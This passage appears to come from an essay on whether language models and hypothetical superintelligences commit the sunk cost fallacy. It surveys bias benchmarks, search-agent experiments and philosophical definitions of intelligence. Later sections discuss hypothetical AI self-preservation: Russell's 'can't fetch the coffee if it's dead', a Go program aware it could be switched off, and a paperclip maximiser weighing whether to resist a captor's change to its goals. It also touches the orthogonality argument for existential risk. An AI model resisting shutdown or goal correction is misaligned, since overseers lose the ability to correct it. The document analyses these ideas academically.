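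The executive also held stock options in the declining division, so he could gain by favouring it. Suppose each $1 million invested raises the declining division's value by $0.8 million and the other's by $1.2 million, and the options pay him 1 per cent of any rise in the declining division. The company does best if the whole $50 million goes to the other division, but the executive makes $400,000 if it all goes to the declining one, whatever he decided in the past. A model that played this role well would put more money into the declining division without committing the sunk cost fallacy.

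The last study also had no comparison group. Barkett and colleagues compare the result with an even split, but an executive with no history and no options might well have given a declining division much less than half. To measure the effect of the past, they needed to remove the twenty years of history and keep the options. All four studies used a single model, so we can't infer from them how later models behave.

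### Benchmarks that combine several biases

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. Each model answered every question twice, once with something meant to trigger a bias and once without. In the family that includes sunk costs, the trigger moved answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points respectively on a 100-point scale. That family also includes anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number), neglect of base rates, and a preference for the status quo, so the averages don't show how much past spending changed the answers, or in which direction.

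Huang and colleagues also looked for biases inside the models. They gave the two open models pairs of prompts that either encouraged or discouraged a bias, measured the difference in the models' internal activity, and used it to shift that activity away from the bias. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent overall. For the group of biases that includes sunk costs, however, they told the models that earlier examples were or weren't a reliable guide to the future. These prompts didn't mention money already spent, so the method may have changed how much a model relies on precedent without affecting how it treats sunk costs.

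Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions for this family for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which gave 20 models 30,000 tests of 30 biases. According to an appendix to *CogBias*, they found that models continue failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs. This overstates their result, because they tested escalation of commitment by varying who made the earlier decision, not how much had been spent. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest bias in the direction humans show, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation and 0.60 for anchoring.

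Kraishan gave five of these escalation questions to seven newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All seven leaned slightly against the human pattern, as o4-mini did when it invested alone, but five questions are too few to be sure.

Kraishan also varied how much the models could reason before answering, but this made no reliable difference across six biases. Extra reasoning might have helped, because the lottery experiment suggested that people avoid the sunk cost effect by noticing that they need to think. However, some models hardly used the extra allowance. GPT-5.1 produced about 117 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. The models also didn't escalate as people do, so extra reasoning had no human-like escalation to remove.

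### Answers from training text

A model may recognize a famous experiment and repeat what it has read, either the answer that economists recommend or the one that most participants gave. Neither answer would show how the model decides in an unfamiliar case.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. They asked it whether someone was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because anyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev was right all 500 times on the well-known version of this question and wrong all 500 times on a new version.

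They also gave Jev an investment question from Arkes and Blumer, along with an edited version. Jev refused to invest in all 2,000 responses, so its choices showed no sunk cost effect. But when money had already been spent, the probability it gave to investing rose from 1 per cent to about 6 or 7 per cent in the original, and from zero to about 9 per cent in the edited version.

Part of that rise may be reasonable. In Arkes and Blumer's question about the plane that radar can't detect, for example, past spending also changes what the last $1 million will buy. If the same was true of the versions given to Jev, the probability could rise even for a model that ignored the money already spent.

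Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether models were giving answers learned from training text. The prompts varied in whether they named the psychological effect under study and whether they used the textbook scenario or an invented one. In the tests of conformity, the tendency to go along with a group that is plainly wrong, gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed 83 per cent of the time on the textbook task.

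The same model showed almost no sunk cost effect in any version. Mentioning a past investment changed how often it continued by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. Naming the effect made no difference, so the model wasn't imitating the people in the original experiments. Bose notes that Pagliaro found in 2026 that eight models showed weak or negligible sunk cost effects.

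Bose's scenarios were easy, however, because they described the project as having poor prospects and abandoning it as more cost-effective. Even the agent that adds a tenth of its past spending to the value of continuing would stop if it had spent 100 and expected to lose 50 by going on. A test can detect a habit of this size only if continuing and quitting are nearly equal in value.

Other results conflict. According to Imperatrice and colleagues, in 2025 He and Liu found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while in 2026 Chen and colleagues found effects that varied in strength and direction with the model and the conditions.

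### Agents that have searched in the wrong place

In this research, an agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching or running programs, often for many steps. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied how these agents respond to work that has led nowhere. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and organizations. In one, the agent has to find out which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. One chain of documents leads to the answer, while another leads through the organizing committee to a different organization and has no connection with the answer.

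Xiao and Yu gave each agent a fabricated record of ten earlier steps. In one version, the steps followed the dead end. In the other, they were equally long but concerned irrelevant documents. Both versions left the agent twelve more actions. Xiao and Yu then measured how often the agent switched to the productive chain.

After the irrelevant steps, every agent except Qwen3-Next switched in all of its runs. After the dead end, eight of the nine agents switched less often. Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 87 to 23.5 per cent, and the rates of the other seven fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

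A sunk cost effect could explain this, but so could a difference between the records. The dead-end record contained leads that seemed relevant to the question, such as the organizing committee of the Norwick Trials, while the names in the irrelevant record had nothing to do with it. An agent that ignored past effort might still follow those leads because they seemed promising. Ten steps without an answer should have made them seem less promising, but an agent that missed this would be misjudging evidence rather than giving weight to its past effort.

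Another comparison supports this explanation. Xiao and Yu gave agents a written summary of earlier work and told them that either they or a previous assistant had done the work. They detected no difference between the two versions in any of the ten models they tested this way. Staw's experiment suggests that people would have responded differently depending on whose work it was.

Xiao and Yu also ran a version in which agents did the work themselves. The search tool steered the first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. Many agents answered before they reached a normal search. The table compares the two versions.

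| Model | Fabricated record: fall in switching, in points | Own work: runs that reached a normal search | Own work: switching in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
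| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |

Qwen3-Next seems extremely resistant to switching in the first version of the test. In the second, it usually answered too soon, but when it kept searching it nearly always switched. This difference is hard to explain by a general tendency to stick with an option because of the effort already spent on it.

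Agents on long tasks may also repeat themselves because they lose track of what they have done. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes programming agents that reread files and repeated failed actions more often as a conversation grew longer. Judged by their repeated attempts, these agents would look committed to a failing approach, even if they no longer took account of having tried it.

Language model agents can also give up on plans too easily. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) tested an agent on puzzle games that took hundreds of moves. The agent kept to its plan when it had a separate record of its commitments, and abandoned the plan almost constantly when it didn't. This result comes from only two usable runs, but it suggests that for some agents, failing to persist is a more urgent problem than persisting because of sunk costs.

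### More capable models

No one has shown that the sunk cost effect weakens as language models become more capable. In 2024, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's capability and its overall level of bias, but they combined all 30 biases they tested, and the models they used are now old.

A more recent comparison, using search agents, gave conflicting results on whether more capable models show a larger effect. With a fabricated record, the effect was larger in the more capable model of each family. It rose from 6.7 points in Haiku 4.5 to 15 in Opus 5, and from 3.6 in GPT-5.6 Luna to 5 in GPT-5.6 Sol, though the GPT-5.6 difference is well within the margin of error. When the agents did the work themselves, Opus 5 switched more often than Haiku 4.5, both overall and among runs that reached a normal search. Xiao and Yu call this version exploratory, and the agents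 that kept searching may have differed from those that stopped early.

Simple investment questions are unlikely to show whether greater capability reduces the sunk cost effect, because several models already show little or no effect on such questions. A better test would give models of different ability a choice between nearly equal options and randomly vary how much had already been spent. This would be much easier to do with models than with people, because researchers can run as many identical copies of a model as they like.

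## What the dispute shows about intelligence

To test whether more capable models honour sunk costs less, researchers first have to decide how to measure capability. If they measure how well models choose means to their ends, honouring sunk costs lowers the score, so the definition itself creates a link. They could instead measure performance in chemistry, translation and chess, and then test whether a link exists. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would ignore sunk costs also has to choose between these ways of defining intelligence.

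### Intelligence as choosing means well

Bostrom roughly defines intelligence as instrumental rationality. On that definition, an agent that pays 30 for a chance worth 24, and gets nothing else it wants, is less intelligent for doing so, and a perfectly intelligent agent would never do it. Because this follows from the definition, it tells us little about how any real machine would behave.

Suppose engineers build a system that designs computer chips better than any human team, but keeps paying for designs it should have dropped. Someone who equates intelligence with instrumental rationality can say that the system isn't fully intelligent, but it will still design excellent chips and waste money. We would want to know whether a given powerful system is intelligent in this sense, and we can't learn that from the definition.

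### Intelligence as success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) based their definition on what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition as a formula.

An environment, for them, is anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the coins. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's intelligence is then

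Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and Σ means that we add up the results for all environments. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

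Simple environments therefore receive most of the weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

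Because the score is a sum, an agent can do badly in one environment and make up for it in others. A fault that appears in many environments may also lower the score only slightly in each. Suppose an agent has spent 100 on each of many projects and must decide whether to continue them. The value of continuing rather than quitting is equally likely to be anything from −100 to +100. An agent that ignores past spending gains 25 per decision on average. An agent that adds a tenth of its past spending to the value of continuing makes a mistake only when continuing would lose less than 10. This happens in one decision out of twenty, so the agent still gains 24.75 on average, or 99 per cent as much.

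The habit does far more harm when the agent has spent more. If it has spent 1,000 on each project, it never quits, and its average gain is zero, no better than tossing a coin. Whether an agent with a sunk cost habit can still score very high depends on how strong the habit is and how much the agent usually has at stake.

An agent can also avoid the fallacy and get a terrible score. The least intelligent agent Legg and Hutter consider, apart from any that try to fail, acts at random and so gives past spending no weight. Removing the fallacy does not always raise an agent's score either. The program that kept switching projects nearly tripled its earnings when it gained a bonus for past spending, so by this kind of measure the fallacy made it more intelligent.

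*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares Legg and Hutter's definition with one by Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition might favour the program with the bonus too, since the bonus helps it cope with unreliable estimates. Legg and Hutter leave limited resources out of theirs. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

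AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest possible score. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, so past spending affects its choices only as evidence about future reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and an agent that comes close to its score may still honor sunk costs.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the language it is written in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer could follow, some choice of language gives that policy a score as close to the maximum as we like. This includes the policy of adding a tenth of past spending to the value of continuing.

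Their proof also shows how AIXI might refuse to quit. They give it a language in which one of the simplest environments gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from a chosen policy. If the policy is "never abandon a project", AIXI will finish everything it starts, unless it expects almost no reward from carrying on. It never discovers that quitting is safe, because it never quits. This would look like an extreme case of the sunk cost fallacy, but AIXI would be carrying on because of a false belief about the future.

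Such languages are contrived. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that uses random programs written in a simple language. The agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the language didn't alter the general result. This is some reassurance for ordinary comparisons, although the test used only one basic language.

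None of these scores measures how an agent reaches its decisions. Legg and Hutter accept this, and would call a gigantic table of prepared answers intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, would prefer the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", and says that what matters is whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever its inner process. He notes that many possible designs, including neural networks, don't work by maximising an explicit utility function. An agent can therefore be highly effective without calculating whether pV is greater than c.

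Armstrong's test measures whether an agent achieves its own goals, while Legg and Hutter's formula measures the rewards an agent gets from its environment. The younger lexicographer finishes her predecessor's dictionary because she wants his work to come to something. She would score lower for this under Legg and Hutter's formula, as would someone who had made an accounting error, but only the person who made the error would score lower under Armstrong's test.

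### Intelligence as broad ability

Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparison with people, and people honour sunk costs. A machine could do the same in every field and still be far better than any human in all of them.

Bostrom allows for this when he says that a superintelligence might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. He says it in a parenthesis while discussing agents that lack moral insight, and gives no example. The word "domain" suggests a fault limited to one area, like that of a good engineer who bargains badly. A habit of honoring sunk costs would be harder to confine to one area, since nearly every area has projects that can fail.

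The parenthesis still matters, because with it Bostrom gives up any strict inference that a superintelligence must be ideally rational. He says only that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise its true instrumental reasons for acting.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that even this tendency is weaker than people assume. In *Rational and Irrational Thought*, published in Scientific American, he says he coined "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) define rationality as acting appropriately given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They say common IQ tests measure neither directly.

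Stanovich and West find that intelligence is only weakly related to many measures of rational thinking. They use this to answer the objection that IQ tests may measure rational thinking indirectly, if the same mental processes produce both kinds of performance. Among university students, the tendency to favour one's own side when judging evidence is almost unrelated to intelligence. Scores on many tests of scientific and probabilistic reasoning correlate with intelligence at about 0.20 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, intelligence accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

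However, IQ tests may measure more rationality than Stanovich and West allow. Legg and Hutter point out that a question such as "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" has no single logically correct answer. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. We answer 10 because we prefer the simpler rule, and knowing when to prefer a simpler explanation is surely part of fitting beliefs to evidence.

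The distinction also depends on using "intelligence" narrowly. According to University of Toronto Magazine, Stanovich is content to limit the term to what IQ tests measure. If good decision-making counted as part of intelligence, as it does in many definitions, his clever but irrational people would be less intelligent than their test scores suggest. Bostrom's superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains, which presumably include making decisions as well as solving puzzles. Dysrationalia shows that people can be good at solving puzzles and bad at making decisions, but this doesn't mean that a machine far better than people at both would have the same gap.

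Stanovich and West also think rationality has too many parts for any single type of question to measure. A system that avoided one error could therefore still make others. They add that some of what people learn makes them less rational. The rule "Don't waste", which Arkes and Ayton blamed for the sunk cost effect, would be an example, and a system that learned from human writing could pick it up.

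### Arguments that use two meanings at once

Popular reasoning about sunk costs tends to start from one meaning of "intelligence" and finish with another. It introduces a superintelligence as something that beats people at nearly everything, then treats it as an ideal chooser of means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar shift in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

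- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that the first premise requires general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the kind people have. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

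Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They don't discuss sunk costs, but their general knows when to give up a failing project, whereas a soldier ordered to hold a hill might defend it brilliantly long after it had stopped being worth holding.

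Müller and Cannon ask why an AI with the breadth of general intelligence wouldn't also question its goals. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off. If it can realise that, they ask, why couldn't it also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider the idea but needn't accept it. An agent has to judge whether another goal would be better by the standard of its present goal. A machine built to make paperclips will compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its present goal will usually lead to the most. Häggström therefore sees no need for a second kind of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts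 all of it as instrumental.

He concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then obey. He doubts that there are, but admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent's final goals can be stable.

Häggström seems to have the stronger argument, at least for agents that have a definite final goal. It is less clear what he can say about agents that don't. He attributes people's readiness to change their goals to confusion about what they want, and a machine that had learned from people might be confused in the same way.

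His distinction between considering an idea and accepting it applies to sunk costs. If a friend tells an agent that its 100 is gone whether it quits or not, that is a fact, and a more intelligent agent should accept it more quickly. If the friend says that finishing things isn't worth wanting, the agent can understand the remark perfectly and still have no reason to agree. Greater intelligence should therefore weaken the accounting error, but it needn't weaken a desire to finish.

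In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor (2018) applies a broader version of Müller and Cannon's charge to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book and judges how likely several outcomes would be under each.

| Outcome | Ability at most human mental tasks | A single quantity, like IQ | Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning |
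|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Great skill at everything from hacking to persuasion | Highly unlikely to be missing | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals, such as maximising paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Fodor concludes that no single meaning of intelligence makes all of these outcomes plausible together, although he admits that his ratings are vague and subjective. A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so rapid self-improvement doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The reader also noted that some famous intellectuals have made bizarre moral errors, which suggests that broad ability doesn't prevent strange goals. Both points weaken particular ratings, but people still need to say which meaning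 of intelligence they are using in an argument.

In a row for "ignores sunk costs", the entry in the last column would be "almost by definition", and the entries in the other two would have to be "unclear".

### Predicting that an agent will be rational

Forecasters often assume that powerful agents will be rational. How much rationality they need to assume depends on what they are predicting.

Some forecasts about how machines will behave require only that the machines be roughly competent. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expects machines to protect themselves without being told to, because a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". An agent that tends to honor sunk costs could work that out as well as any other. It would also see that money and computing power were useful. Bostrom presents these forecasts as likely to hold across many agents and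 situations, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute them.

Other forecasts hold only if the agent lacks a specific bias. Examples are that nobody could sell an agent a worthless attempt at something, that a firm run by an AI would leave a market as soon as staying became unprofitable, and that a superintelligence would ignore sunk costs. The agent that made 99 per cent of the possible gains would do nearly everything forecast from its competence, but it would not ignore sunk costs.

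The missing 1 per cent could also matter more than it seems, because that figure is an average over decisions nobody had selected. A contractor who knew about the habit would offer the agent only the deals in which it went wrong. Forecasting how an agent will fare against an opponent requires knowing the agent's particular weaknesses, which an overall score does not show.

The more biases a forecast rules out, the less likely it is to be right. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of being free of each of 30 biases. If these chances are independent, it has only a 21 per cent chance of being free of them all. The chances may well not be independent, because an agent that had learned to inspect and repair its own reasoning might remove many biases together. The forecast would then depend on whether the agent has such a method and uses it, which depends on its design and history.

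Bostrom describes other ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. One is to ask what its designers wanted and whether they were skilled enough to achieve it. Another applies to a machine that starts as a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep some human motives even after its makers had greatly enhanced it. A forecaster using this second method would expect the machine to keep the human dislike of waste unless something removed it.

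It can also be unclear what rationality requires. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Under both classical decision theories, the paperclip maximiser should obey. Under a newer one, functional decision theory, it should apparently refuse, since the theory's supporters designed it partly to make agents immune to this sort of blackmail. Häggström suspects that most advanced agents would try to be rational, but thinks we may need to know which theory is correct before we can predict how they will reason.

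The simplest sunk cost case doesn't have this problem. If an agent wants only money, nobody else will react to its decision, and a final attempt costs 30 for a chance worth 24, quitting is rational under all three theories. A forecaster only has to work out whether a particular agent would quit. When a rival is watching to see whether the agent backs down, the forecaster also has to work out what a rational agent would do.
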